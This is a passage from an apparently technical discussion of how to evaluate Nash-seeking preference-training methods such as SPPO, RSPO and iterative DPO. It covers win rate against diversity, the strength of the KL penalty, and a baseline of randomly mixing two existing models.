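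To draw the same curves for Nash-seeking training, researchers would train SPPO, RSPO and iterative DPO from one starting model on the same prompts, using several penalty strengths for each method that has one. They would then sample perhaps 16 responses per prompt from each trained model at several temperatures. They would need to measure win rate and diversity on the same 16 responses, so that both scores describe the same policy. They would also need a temperature curve for the starting model, because a method might only have the same effect as changing that model's temperature.

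Tang and colleagues' tests of different penalties provide only limited evidence because most lack a diversity score. Their results suggest that the penalty doesn't simply trade quality for variety. On Llama 3 8B, reverse KL raised the length-controlled win rate above SPPO's, while forward KL with a weight of 0.1 lowered it to 36.6%. An extremely strong penalty of either kind would leave the model almost untrained. Win rate can therefore rise and then fall as the penalty gets stronger, and a test at only one strength could be on either side of the peak.

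### What counts as a gain

A method improves the tradeoff if it has more diversity than the alternatives at the same win rate, or a higher win rate at the same diversity, by more than the variation between repeated training runs. To attribute the improvement to the equilibrium, researchers would also have to compare the methods at the same KL divergence from the starting model. If two methods' curves of diversity against win rate cross, neither method is better overall, and the choice depends on how much quality an application needs.

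A new method also has to beat random switching between existing models. Suppose model X has a raw win rate of 40% and a 20% chance that two samples differ, while model Y has a win rate of 20% and a 60% chance. A developer who flips a coin to choose the model for each response gets a win rate of exactly 30%, because win rate is linear. The chance that two samples differ is at least 40%, because this measure is concave, meaning a mixture never scores below the average of its parts. The coin flip therefore has the same win rate and more diversity than a new method that scores 30% and 38%, even though that method would fill a gap between X and Y on the chart.
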